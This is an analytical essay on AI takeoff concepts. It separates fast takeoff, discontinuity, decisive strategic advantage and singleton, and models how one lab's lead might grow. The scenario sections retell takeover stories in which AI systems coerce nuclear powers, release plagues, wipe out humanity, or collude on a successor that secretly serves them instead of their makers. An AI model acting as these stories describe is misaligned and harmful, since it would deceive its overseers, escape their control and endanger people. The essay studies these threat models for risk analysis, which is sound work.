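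Hanson's term "local explosion" has more built into its definition than any of these. He used it for the scenario he found hard to accept, in which a single project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources builds a single machine. Within a short time, such as a few weeks, the machine goes from usually losing to one human with ordinary tools to being so powerful that it easily takes over the world. A local explosion is therefore, by definition, fast, confined to one project and enough to give that project's machine at least a DSA. Since every local explosion leads to a DSA by definition, the only empirical question is how likely a local explosion is. Hanson thought it very unlikely, mainly because he didn't see how one project could out-innovate the rest of the world.

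The example of Alder and Birch leaves open whether Alder could take over the world before Birch caught up. If it couldn't, perhaps because the necessary factories would take a month to build, its rise to superintelligence in three days would not be a local explosion. The rise also wouldn't be a local explosion if Alder were a government program that used a third of the world's resources.

The term "local explosion" combines several claims, so someone can reject it by rejecting any one of them. Hanson has argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double within months, which would be fast in calendar time, yet writers often list his view under "slow takeoff".

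### Breaks from a trend

Some writers care less about how long a takeoff lasts than about whether it breaks with past progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which sets out Katja Grace's approach, defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level expected from extrapolating the past. Its size is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate. For example, the ratings of chess programs jumped in 2007 by a little more than five years' worth of earlier progress. Because the comparison is with the past trend, the size of the jump doesn't depend on how far behind the second-best program was.

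If the step from human level to superintelligence would have taken twenty years at the old pace, Alder's takeoff is a discontinuity of about twenty years, even though Birch lags by only one week. Birch's takeoff is not a discontinuity in the state of the art, because Alder reached the same level a week earlier. If the two labs had finished at the same moment, the discontinuity would still have been about twenty years, but neither lab would have had a lead.

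Even Alder's three-day takeoff would not be a discontinuity if progress had been speeding up for years and a careful forecaster could have extrapolated to it. AI Impacts accepts that choosing how to extrapolate takes judgment. It also notes that a feedback loop in which each step is only slightly faster than the last would not strictly be a discontinuity, though it could look much like one to the people living through it. An intelligence explosion therefore doesn't imply a discontinuity by definition.

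The answer also depends on what is measured. In a written exchange about takeoff speeds (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky argued that one can always find something that changed continuously. For example, an hour before the first nuclear pile became critical, there was a pile that was almost critical. AlphaGo, the program with which DeepMind beat leading Go players, added only a little innovation to earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in Go performance. By the same reasoning, Alder's system could add little to the ideas in AI research and still be a huge jump in what AI systems can do.

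When AI Impacts discusses why discontinuities matter, it suggests that a discontinuity lends itself to one party gaining a DSA, and that a DSA "arguably" requires a large discontinuity. These are empirical claims. AI Impacts' definition supports neither, because it doesn't include the position of the second-best project.

"Continuous takeoff" is roughly the opposite of a discontinuity. Matthew Barnett's *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) defines it as development that roughly follows the extrapolated trend. Barnett then restates this to mean that at no point does a single project lunge forward and create an AI much more competent than any project before it. The restatement comes close to mentioning rivals, but the words "before it" make the comparison one with earlier projects. Barnett's example of fast, continuous progress is image generators. Between 2014 and late 2018, one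 family of them went from poor black-and-white pictures of faces to nearly photorealistic ones, with each paper making minor improvements on the last and using more computing power.

Barnett explicitly allows that a nation or company could pull far ahead of others during a continuous takeoff. This fits the definition, since a project can be the only one keeping up with the trend. Alder's three-day takeoff was continuous if a forecaster would have predicted it, even though Alder had the only superintelligence for a week. But a reader who remembers only the phrase about a single project lunging forward may well conclude that "continuous" rules out a large lead.

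*Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a table on Issa Rice's wiki, uses "discontinuity" to mean that one project suddenly has much more advanced AI than everyone else in the world combined, which is a lead by definition. If Alder and Birch had finished together, there would have been a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense but not in Rice's. It is easy to make a bad argument by starting with AI Impacts' sense and ending with Rice's: history suggests that AI will break from its trend, a break from the trend is a discontinuity, and a discontinuity puts one project far ahead.

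### The whole economy

Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* defines slow and fast takeoff by the growth of world output. In a slow takeoff, world output completes a doubling over four years before the first one-year doubling begins. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with around 3 percent at present.

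The definition counts total output, regardless of who produces it, so one company could own all the new wealth in a slow takeoff, or a hundred equal companies could share it in a fast one. The definition also doesn't refer to how quickly any AI system improves. If weaker AI had already doubled the economy over the four years before day 0, Alder and Birch would be part of a slow takeoff, even though each went from human level to superintelligence in three days. If growth had stayed at 3 percent until day 0 and output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would be fast. If both labs locked their systems away and output never doubled within a single year, neither label would clearly apply.

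Yudkowsky objected that an AI could become powerful enough to take over before it had much effect on the economy. He thought the most likely scenario was that growth stays at about 5 percent a year and then everyone suddenly dies. He was willing to call this a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense if an AI that consumes the solar system within a few days counts as doubling world output. Whether the definition covers such an extreme case therefore depends on how one measures output, which seems to be a weakness.

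Baumann, in *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, proposes measuring the share of global economic activity that comes from autonomous AI systems. The length of a takeoff could be the time this share takes to rise from 10 to 90 percent. The measure adds up the contributions of all AI systems, so one giant system and a million small ones can produce the same figure. Baumann considers it an advantage that the measure works in both cases. It also avoids having to say when AI reaches "human level". Baumann expects AI to have a different mix of strengths and weaknesses from people, so a system that matches them at every intellectual task will already be far better at most. Tom Davidson uses a similar measure, which *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes as the time from AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them.

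Baumann's measure can't be applied to Alder and Birch without more information. AI's share of the economy might not reach 10 percent until years after day 10, or it might have passed 90 percent before day 0 because of many narrower systems.

Baumann also suggests that calendar time may be the wrong measure of how long a takeoff lasts. "Economic time" measures how much the economy grows during the takeoff, and "political time" measures how much the relative power of individuals, institutions and values changes. Ten years of political time would contain ten times as much change in relative power as an average year does now.

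Political time does involve rivals, because it measures change in the balance of power. A takeoff is fast in political time if that balance hardly changes while it happens. If Alder used its first few days alone to seize control of the world, relative power would change enormously, so the takeoff would be very slow in political time. Calling a takeoff "fast" in this sense therefore comes close to ruling out the takeover that people usually associate with the word.

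### How leads get into the description

Writers who leave a lead over rivals out of their definition of takeoff sometimes include one when they describe it. Christiano's definition is only about output, but in the same essay he describes the fast scenario as one in which weaker AI systems are nothing compared to the real AGI (artificial general intelligence), and adds, "Whoever builds AGI has a decisive strategic advantage." Read charitably, this describes what believers in fast takeoff tend to expect. But a reader who treats it as part of the definition will think that a four-year doubling of output would rule out such an advantage, which the definition doesn't support. When Yudkowsky replied to this passage, he objected to its figures for economic growth but did not address the sentence about decisive strategic advantage.

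Scott Alexander's retelling of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, similarly counts it as an advantage of a fast takeoff that a single actor, whoever has the first AI, would have complete control over the process. Alder might have such control for a few days if Birch were a week behind, but it would be hard to say that Alder had it at all if Birch were an hour behind, even though the takeoff would be just as fast in both cases.

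Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* first defines a soft takeoff by its pace, as roughly like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. In the comments, Kokotajlo writes that being distributed is "a big part of what it means to be soft". The review asks how likely a DSA is, given a soft takeoff. If "soft" refers only to pace, the answer depends on evidence about leads, but if it also means that many actors share in the progress, a large lead is less likely by definition. The review seems to need the first meaning, since it also considers a takeoff of several years in which a single corporation does 30 percent of the strategically relevant research.

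Rice's table has a single column for DSA and unipolar outcomes, under a heading about whether one project can get massively ahead. The column combines a lead, the ability to take over the world, and the state of the world afterwards. A project that was massively ahead but unable to defeat a nuclear power would have the lead without the other two, and the table has no way to record this.

The table compares five views. Apart from a question mark, the columns for discontinuity and DSA have the same answers in every row except Kokotajlo's, which combines no discontinuity with a DSA. Rice finds this combination a little weird because an actor with a DSA could probably produce a discontinuity soon afterwards. That may well be true, but it is a prediction about what the actor would do next. Rice also suggests replacing the column with two questions, whether there is a DSA and, if so, whether it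 came from a discontinuity. This would help but still leave out whether the holder ended up in charge.

Other definitions include power in the end point of a takeoff. Baumann describes a common usage in which a takeoff ends with superintelligence and the DSA that "ensues", and adds in a footnote that an actor could get a DSA without superintelligence. LessWrong's reference entry *AI Takeoff* goes further, defining takeoff as the process by which an AGI becomes superintelligent and capable enough to control the fate of civilization. By this definition even a soft takeoff lasting decades ends with something close to a DSA, so knowing that a takeoff was fast would not help us tell whether it produced one. The entry also describes a hard takeoff as a local increase in capability, which builds a lead over rivals into the definition.

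*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* uses "Foom" for the idea that an AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent within days or hours and then disempower or kill humanity, so takeover is part of the definition. An AI that improved just as quickly and then behaved well would not have gone "Foom" in this sense. The definition is fine for an essay that sets out to refute the whole scenario, but it would be misleading to treat evidence for rapid improvement alone as evidence for Foom.

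Baumann finds a related assumption in discussions of timing. People who expect the first powerful AI to lead to a singleton with a DSA treat when powerful AI will arrive and when the world's distribution of power will settle into a lasting state as the same question. Baumann thinks centuries could separate the two events, and that the lasting state could also be extinction or a stable balance between several powers rather than a singleton.

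### Speed and concentration as separate questions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) separates most of these ideas explicitly. Carlsmith uses "take-off" for the transition from one level of frontier AI capability to a much higher and riskier one, and distinguishes five variants:

- In a *fast* take-off, the transition is very rapid.
- In a *discontinuous* take-off, it is much faster than some historical extrapolation would have predicted.
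- A *concentrated* take-off leaves one actor or group with much more powerful AI-based capabilities than anyone else. The actor may be an AI system itself.
- An *intelligence explosion* is a period of explosive growth driven by feedback loops in which AI improves AI.
- *Recursive self-improvement* is one particular system repeatedly using its abilities to improve itself.

Carlsmith points out that a takeoff can be fast while remaining on trend, spread across many actors and driven by something other than feedback. For example, a "hardware overhang" could make takeoff fast without feedback. This is Bostrom's term for a situation in which far more computing power is already available than the first suitable software needs. Once the software exists, people can run a great deal of it at once. If it were public, many actors could do so on the same day.

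Of the five variants, only the concentrated take-off includes a comparison with rivals, and even this doesn't imply a DSA. Because its definition uses the word "leaves", whether a take-off counts as concentrated also depends on when one looks. On day 3, Alder's take-off is concentrated. By day 10, Birch has reached the level that Alder had reached a week earlier. Alder may be further ahead than ever if it kept improving in the meantime, but the labs are level if it stopped or ran into a limit.

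Carlsmith says some people assume that existential risk from power-seeking AI requires some combination of these five conditions. He disagrees and assumes none of them in the rest of his report. He thinks they can affect the risk, but that serious risks could arise without any of them.

Several newer works also separate speed from leads. *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of five scenarios from the European think tank CFG, uses one variable for whether automated research makes AI capabilities grow rapidly or progress levels off, and another for how concentrated AI development is. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses "intelligence recursion" for fully autonomous AI research and development. If the cycles are fast enough and don't soon level off, they could lead to an intelligence explosion, which could give a state a "strategic monopoly". The paper adds that a recursion could outpace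 rivals even if the improvements were not explosive.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* uses a comparative measure that doesn't involve rivals. Its multiplier is the time a regular agent needs for a task divided by the time a superintelligent agent needs for it. In one pair of simulated tasks, adding noise slowed the superintelligent agent from 12 steps to 13 but raised the multiplier to 7.5, because the regular agent wasted so much time on unproductive hypotheses. A large multiplier also doesn't imply a lead over another lab. If Alder's and Birch's systems both have a multiplier of 7.5, neither is ahead of the other, though both are far ahead of an ordinary researcher.

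| Definition | What it measures | Are rivals part of it? | Alder and Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's fast takeoff | The time one system takes to get from human level to far above present-day humanity | No | Both labs have one. |
| Yudkowsky's FOOM | How fast one AI rises, and how far above everything else it ends up | Yes: it implies a large lead. | Alder has one. Strictly, Birch doesn't. |
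| Hanson's local explosion | The speed and power of one small project's machine | Yes: it implies a lead and at least a DSA. | Alder has one only if it could take over the world before Birch caught up. |
| AI Impacts: discontinuity | How far an advance is above the past trend, in years of progress | No | Alder's takeoff is one unless the trend predicted it. Birch's isn't. |
| Barnett: continuous takeoff | Whether development follows the past trend | No: the comparison is with earlier projects. | Only if the trend predicted Alder's takeoff. |
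| Rice: discontinuity | One project's AI against everyone else's combined | Yes: it implies a large lead. | Alder has one on day 3 if no other lab is close. |
| Christiano's fast takeoff | The growth of world output | No | It depends on growth before and after day 0. |
| Baumann: length of the transition | The share of the economy that comes from all AI systems together | No, though political time counts changes in relative power. | It depends on how widely people use AI. |
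| Carlsmith: fast take-off | The time between two levels of frontier capability | No | Yes |
| Carlsmith: concentrated take-off | The gap between one actor's AI and everyone else's | Yes: it implies a large lead. | Yes on day 3. On day 10 it depends on whether Alder kept improving. |

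## Scenarios in which the three ideas come apart

Writers on AI risk have published takeover stories much more detailed than the example of Alder and Birch. In 2021, Clarke and Martin compared seven well-known ones. They count a story as a takeover if AI systems with goals that are bad by human standards end up making the most consequential decisions about the future. They sort the stories by speed, by whether one AI system or many take over, and by how the systems came to have the wrong goals. A story is fast if AI capabilities jump over a very short period by much more than past progress would suggest.

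Speed and the number of AI systems are separate variables in this typology, and every combination of the two has at least one story. The fast stories include the classic scenario, which has one AI, and "Flash economy", which has several. Four of the five slow stories have many AIs, and the fifth, "Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage", has a single winner. But the typology doesn't record whether anyone had a DSA, and the number of AI systems isn't enough to tell whether a singleton formed, so answering either question requires a closer look at the stories.

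### Several superintelligences that divide the world

The AI researcher Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or AI is the cause. In one of them, "Flash economy", a company launches a digital currency and, to encourage its use, gives away software that can negotiate deals. Developers use the software to build decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which are programs that do business much as companies do. There are five DAOs by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 90 many of them can predict human institutions extremely reliably, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. Most people are pleased, since goods are cheap and one DAO starts giving away houses.

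Early in the second year, a DAO persuades the nuclear powers to disarm, partly by sending armed drones to some of their leaders. Three DAOs then start to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. One of the three expands faster than the others, but to avoid conflict they agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into three cone-shaped sectors. Humans eventually die out as the factories use up or destroy resources such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

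The fastest-growing of the three DAOs has a lead but apparently no decisive strategic advantage. Each DAO fortifies its sector in case of a future war, which would make little sense if one of them could overpower the other two at will. There is also no singleton, because no agency stands above the three.

Together, however, the DAOs can overpower humanity. Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) calls this a "coordination DSA", which a set of AI agents has if it could take over by coordinating and is able to coordinate. An agent with a "unilateral DSA" could take over without help from other AIs. Carlsmith also describes "correlation DSAs", in which many AIs seek power separately, perhaps while fighting each other, and humans end up disempowered anyway. A correlation DSA need not involve a DSA in Bostrom's sense, because there may be no actor or coalition that could dominate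 the world.

In Clarke and Martin's summary, the systems in "Flash economy" become superintelligent over several months. That is fast by their measure but moderate by Bostrom's, under which a fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days. The difference could matter, because they describe the jump as slow enough for the systems to share capabilities, and this sharing is why there are several superintelligent systems. But suppose the negotiating software is already running in fifty places when someone publishes a trick that makes every copy superintelligent within two days. This version may be less plausible, but it is just as consistent, and it is fast by both measures.

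### A slow takeoff with one winner

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, imagines a soft takeoff, with no sudden jump. At some point the leading AI companies "go quiet", keeping their own discoveries secret while still using public research, with enormous funding from investors or governments. The leader is a year ahead of the next project. Spying, leaks and sales may cut the lead to six months, but by then so much happens in six months that the leader might be able to take over the world. In Clarke and Martin's retelling, AI systems are already at work across the economy when one of them buys more computing hardware, improves itself, pulls ahead of the others and defeats all opposition.

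So a DSA doesn't require a fast takeoff in Clarke and Martin's sense. If the Industrial Revolution took about a century, a soft takeoff 10 to 100 times faster would take one to ten years, which is again a different label on Bostrom's scale, moderate. "Flash economy" and this story are therefore classified differently by Clarke and Martin's measure but may both be moderate by Bostrom's. A takeoff lasting forty years would be slow by both measures and could still produce a DSA if the leader kept its secrets for longer, which is harder to believe but not contradictory.

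Kokotajlo also suggests that a project that gave its AI the right goals might refrain from taking over and instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized AGI projects. As long as the UN's new power didn't extend much beyond the ban, this would be a DSA without a singleton.

### Sotala's routes to a DSA

A DSA may not even require the general lead in AI that Kokotajlo's winner has. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Sotala argues that a hard takeoff would be sufficient for rapidly acquiring a DSA but isn't necessary. In this account, a DSA depends on whether some offensive ability of the AI exceeds humanity's ability to defend itself. In Sotala's example, an AI is much better at biological warfare than humans are at defending against it, and moderately good at logistics and production. It releases plagues, then builds its own infrastructure with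 drone factories it bought legally.

The AI in this scenario could be ordinary in other respects. Sotala thinks a small edge in one crucial skill might be enough if attack is easier than defence, since an attacker has to succeed only once while a defender has to succeed every time. However, the AI must also be able to manage afterwards, and it would gain little by destroying civilization if it still needed electricity from power plants that people run. The abilities it needs also depend on its goals. An AI that only wants to calculate digits of pi can accept more destruction than one that wants currently living people to be happy, so the second AI might need greater abilities to take over in a way that suits it.

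The claim that a hard takeoff is sufficient seems to be true mostly because Sotala describes one as making the AI vastly superior to humans in every respect. Even then, the AI would not necessarily have an advantage over a rival AI.

Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* lists four ways AIs could gain a decisive advantage over humanity. Three are sudden: a hardware overhang, a "speed explosion" in which machines design ever faster machines, and an intelligence explosion. The fourth is gradual. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes, and give the systems more responsibility as they improve, until AI controls large parts of society. The routes can also combine, because an AI that gained power gradually could still find a way to improve itself suddenly.

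### The eight combinations

There are eight combinations of whether a takeoff is fast, whether someone has a DSA, and whether a singleton forms. Here "fast" has Clarke and Martin's meaning, and a DSA counts only if a single AI, project or state holds it before any singleton exists.

The stories so far cover several of these combinations. A fast takeoff produces a DSA but no singleton if we change the end of the classic scenario so that the AI could take over but chooses not to. Carlsmith says that once any AI had a unilateral DSA, people would have to rely on it making that choice.

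Critch's "Production Web", a slower relative of "Flash economy", is an example of a slow takeoff with neither a DSA nor a singleton. Companies automate their management because those that don't will fall behind. Over the years, the automated companies trade more and more with each other, and people lose the ability to stop them. This can happen without any company being able to dominate the others. Critch also tells a version in which companies automate engineering before management, and it ends the same way because the competitive pressure is the same whoever takes each step.

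A singleton without an earlier DSA is easiest to imagine in a slow takeoff. Bostrom points to a long trend towards larger political units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states. A world republic could be the next step even if no state could have conquered the rest.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes the fast version. Two AIs with goals of their own, Agent-4 and Deep-2, have gained influence over weapons in many countries but estimate their chance of taking over at only 10 percent. Elara-3, an AI loyal to the United States, would probably win a war against them but wants to avoid the deaths. The three agree that Deep-2 will get half of space and the other two a quarter each. They then design another AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal, and within a year it runs on most of the world's AI chips.

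This deal resembles the one between the three DAOs, except that it has an enforcer. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* described Consensus-1 as an "Earth-ruling superintelligence" with a robotic police force. That sounds like a singleton, unlike the three armed DAOs with their border agreement. It is less clear that nobody had a DSA before the deal, because the United States may have had one if a better-than-even chance of victory is enough. The scenario would avoid this doubt if the three AIs were equally strong.

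| Fast? | Earlier DSA? | Singleton? | Story | What makes the combination hard to fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The classic scenario | Only plausibility: one project has to outgrow the world. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The classic scenario, but the AI chooses not to take over | Only plausibility: the AI has to keep holding back. |
| Yes | No | Yes | Consensus-1, with three equally strong AIs | Logic, if the singleton's own power counts as a DSA. Otherwise only plausibility. |
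| Yes | No | No | "Flash economy" | Only plausibility: the three DAOs might fight or merge. |
| No | Yes | Yes | "Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage" | Only plausibility: the leader has to keep its secrets. |
| No | Yes | No | Kokotajlo's project that helps the UN | Only plausibility: the project has to hold back. |
| No | No | Yes | A world republic that states form by agreement | Logic, if the republic's own power counts as a DSA. Otherwise only plausibility. |
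| No | No | No | "Production Web" | Very little. |

Only the two combinations with a singleton but no DSA raise a logical difficulty. They are consistent if "no DSA" means that no one had one before the singleton formed, but close to contradictory if it means that no one *ever* has one, because a singleton itself has something close to a DSA.

Of the three ideas, "Flash economy" includes only a fast takeoff, Kokotajlo's restrained project includes only a DSA, and the world republic includes only a singleton. These scenarios show that none of the ideas implies either of the others by definition.

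Even two of these ideas together don't imply the third. A fast takeoff and a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) don't guarantee a singleton, because the AI may not use its advantage. A fast takeoff can also end in a singleton without an earlier DSA, because equally strong AIs can agree to create an enforcer. And a DSA can lead to a singleton after a slow takeoff, as in Kokotajlo's main scenario.

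These results depend on a definition of "fast" that doesn't include power. If we replaced "fast takeoff" with Hanson's "local explosion", every fast scenario without a DSA would be a contradiction, and half of the fast rows would have to be empty.

### What a consistent story can prove

A consistent story can show that a link doesn't hold by definition, but not how likely the story is. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo reported an important flaw in one of the main arguments for expecting a single winner after a slow takeoff. The flaw gives us less reason to expect that outcome, but Kokotajlo's story still shows that a decisive strategic advantage doesn't by definition require a fast takeoff.

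Counting stories wouldn't help, for the same reason. Five of Clarke and Martin's seven are slow, but this reflects what people have chosen to write about. In a comment at the end of the AI Futures Project scenario, Kokotajlo found its rapid upheaval and treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he took them seriously because such things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. Judgments like these are about how likely a scenario is, so accepting or rejecting them wouldn't change anything in the table.

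A story can also seem consistent because it leaves out the details that would reveal a contradiction. For example, the contradiction in "North and South each had a DSA against any response" becomes clear only when one considers what would happen if both used it. The stories here probably avoid this problem because they describe in some detail who could do what, but a one-line scenario would be much weaker evidence of consistency.

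### Would several superintelligences soon become one?

One objection is that a world with several superintelligences is unstable, so "Flash economy" describes only a stage on the way to a singleton. The race ending of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario, seems to support this. An American and a Chinese superintelligence, neither of which has the goals its makers intended, would rather not fight each other. They propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both and has no rival. People think it will serve both countries, but it serves the two AIs.

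Even if every such world ended this way, that would be a fact about what happens later. A pencil balanced on its point will soon fall over, but we can say it is standing without contradicting ourselves. To show that fast takeoff implies a singleton by definition, the objector would have to show that the idea of several superintelligences remaining separate is contradictory. A long stalemate between well-defended rivals doesn't seem to be.

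Whether competing AIs would remain separate is an empirical question, and people disagree about it. In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen considers cooperation between the two AIs implausible because one is much more powerful and negotiating would be difficult. If so, a merger is less likely, although the stronger AI might still win. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, argues that a lasting balance between several AIs is more probable than a singleton, partly because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns and the gaps between competitors are narrow. The outcome also depends on the AIs' goals. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala notes that an AI which turns on its creators might only want more autonomy and the ability to defeat takeover attempts by stronger AIs. A world of such AIs could stay divided for a long time.

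The objection also depends on how long "soon" is. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, but "eventually" could mean thousands of years. If all divided worlds unite given enough time, including those that had a slow takeoff, this would give us no reason to think that a fast takeoff makes a singleton more likely.

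## Does faster progress widen a lead?

Bostrom argues for expecting a single leader after a fast takeoff by comparing the length of the takeoff with the lag between projects. If the takeoff is shorter than the lag, as Alder's was, the two projects' takeoffs never overlap. According to Katja Grace's summary, the runner-up in Bostrom's historical examples was a few months to a few years behind. With lags like these, takeoffs lasting days would almost never overlap, those lasting months or years might or might not, and those lasting decades almost always would.

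Even if the takeoffs overlap, the second project may be too late. Suppose a takeoff lasts a year, with capability rising from 1 to 10 in the first nine months and from 10 to 1,000 in the last three. A rival that starts three months after the leader will be at 10 when the leader reaches 1,000, although the two takeoffs have overlapped for nine months.

The comparison treats the lag between the two projects as fixed, but it may not be. One member of Grace's reading group doubted Bostrom's view that a project watching the leader closely would still need months to change its approach, arguing that anyone with access to the leader's code could run it at once. Another member replied that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was worse, and that the code might depend on the leader's particular hardware. If copying takes a day, a three-day takeoff is longer than the lag, whatever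 the usual gap between projects was before.

In a draft paper on how many superintelligences to expect, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also start from the idea that an AI will end up alone if it gains power quickly compared with the lag. But in their model, the length of the takeoff delays both AIs equally, so it cancels out, leaving only the lag and the times needed for attack and defence.

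### The arithmetic of a lag

Suppose two projects follow the same path, with the second always a time *L* behind the first. If capability grows exponentially at a rate *g*, the leader's capability divided by its rival's is

*e*^(*gt*) / *e*^(*g*(*t* − *L*)) = *e*^(*gL*).

This ratio stays the same as long as *g* and *L* do. It depends only on their product, that is, on how many doublings fit into the lag.

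| Growth | Lag | Doublings within the lag | Leader's capability divided by its rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doubling a year | Six months | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| One doubling a month | Six months | 6 | 64 |
| One doubling a month | Half a month | 0.5 | 1.41 |

If progress becomes twelve times faster and the follower stays six months behind, the leader's advantage grows from six months of progress at the old rate to six years. But if the lag also shrinks twelvefold, to about two weeks, the leader is no further ahead in capability than before.

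In some models of AI progress, growth accelerates so quickly that capability would reach infinity at a finite date *T*. A simple case is capability equal to 1/(*T* − *t*) at time *t*. A rival with a lag of *L* then has capability 1/(*T* − *t* + *L*), so the ratio of the leader's capability to the rival's is 1 + *L*/(*T* − *t*). With a lag of half a year, the leader is 1.5 times as capable as its rival a year before *T*, and 11 times as capable when 0.05 years (about 18 days) remain. The lead widens even though the lag stays the same. But if the lag shrank in proportion to the time remaining, the ratio would stay at 1.5.

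The effect of speed on a lead depends on whether copying, leaks and hiring speed up along with research. Some probably would, since AI engineers that work ten times faster could also reproduce a published method ten times faster. But a rival may still have to wait for a data centre to be built or for a researcher to finish a notice period.

Suppose the leader's capability grows at a rate *g*, while the rival does no research of its own and only copies, closing the gap between them at a rate *c*. The ratio of the leader's capability to the rival's then settles at 1 + *g*/*c*. If both rates are 10 percent a month, compounded continuously, the leader ends up twice as capable as the rival, which lags by about seven months. If the leader's growth becomes ten times faster and copying does not, the leader ends up 11 times as capable, but the lag falls to less than two and a half months. If copying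 also becomes ten times faster, the ratio returns to 2 and the lag falls to about three weeks. A lead can therefore shrink in time while it widens in capability, and people who disagree about whether speed helps the leader may be using different measures of the lead.

Developers partly choose how fast others can copy their work. Bostrom argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that if everyone had the same algorithms or source code, projects would differ mainly in computing power and data. More actors would then have nearly the best AI, and a singleton would be less likely. Even complete openness would leave some lag, since putting someone else's idea into practice takes time and effort.

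Openness also affects who leads. If every project must make every discovery itself, Bostrom expects a project twice the size of another to be more than twice as likely to win. If all projects draw on shared ideas and the winner is whoever adds the last one, a project's chance of winning is roughly proportional to its size. Sharing could therefore narrow the typical lead while making a small group more likely to win, at least if a great deal of computing power is already available when someone finds the last idea.

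### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Kokotajlo's 2019 case for a single winner after a soft takeoff rests on a model in which each project produces innovations at its own rate and decides whether to publish or hoard them. Each project can use its own hoard and everything public, so the one with the largest hoard has the most innovations to work with.

Suppose ten projects each have ten new ideas a year. Nine publish everything, while the tenth uses their ideas and keeps its own secret. After five years the nine have 450 ideas each and the secretive project has 500. The nine each gain 90 ideas a year, so they need almost seven months to reach the secretive project's present level. It has this lead even though it produces only a tenth of the world's ideas. If having more ideas also makes a project better at finding new ones, the secretive project's lead in ideas grows faster still.

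Kokotajlo thought a lead of about 30 years would have been enough to take over the world during the Industrial Revolution. If AI progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common among technology projects. Kokotajlo argued that a project could keep such a lead for a few years, because leaks, spying and the pressure to make money would not become 10 to 100 times greater. People and institutions would be much the same as now, and AI companies already go for years without a profit.

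In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew this last step because it confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in clock time. If all ten projects in the example suddenly become ten times faster, the hoarder is still 50 ideas ahead, but its rivals now gain 900 ideas a year and need only 20 days to reach its present level. To regain its lead of almost seven months, the hoarder would have to be 500 ideas ahead, which would take another four and a half years of perfect secrecy at the new pace.

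If all projects hoard their ideas, they are like Kokotajlo's two cars, which stay three seconds apart while the distance between them grows. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research instead, it is as if a strong wind that pushes both cars equally provided most of the first car's acceleration. The distance between the cars still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds becomes much smaller. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

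This undermines the argument that a soft takeoff makes ordinary leads decisive, but it doesn't show that speed hurts the leader, because the hoarder is as many ideas ahead after the speed-up as before. A commenter asked whether the ability to take over should depend on the lead in ideas, and Kokotajlo agreed that such a model would probably be better. In that model, a general speed-up neither creates nor destroys a decisive lead, as in the last row of the table above.

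The lag still depends heavily on the hoarding project's share of research. With ten equal projects, each year of hoarding adds about 40 days to the lag. If the hoarder does 30 percent of all research, each year adds about five months. Kokotajlo still thought that a corporation with such a share at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably get a DSA. The review also lists ways in which being ahead can help a project extend its lead. A project known to be ahead attracts talent and investment, its users supply it with data, and it can lobby for rules that slow its competitors. But a project that hoards its ideas gives up the income from selling them.

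Another commenter noted that leaks and spying are largely social processes and might not speed up as much as AI research does. Kokotajlo accepted that this made a DSA more likely than in earlier accelerations, but was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lag. Secrecy might even become easier once AI systems do all the research, because rivals would have no employees to bribe or hire away. But a single theft of an AI's weights would give a rival the result of years of hoarding at once.

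### Does the leader have to out-innovate the world?

Hanson objects to a local explosion because a project that begins with a tiny fraction of the world's resources can outgrow the world only if it improves faster than everyone else combined, and everyone else is already trying hard to improve. Better software may make it easier to write more software, but this helps outsiders nearly as much as the project. The project could keep its advances secret, but it would then lose revenue it needs to grow. Hanson also sees intelligence as a large collection of separate skills. To become much better at innovation in general, a project would need better versions of thousands of pieces of software, far more than one team could plausibly produce.

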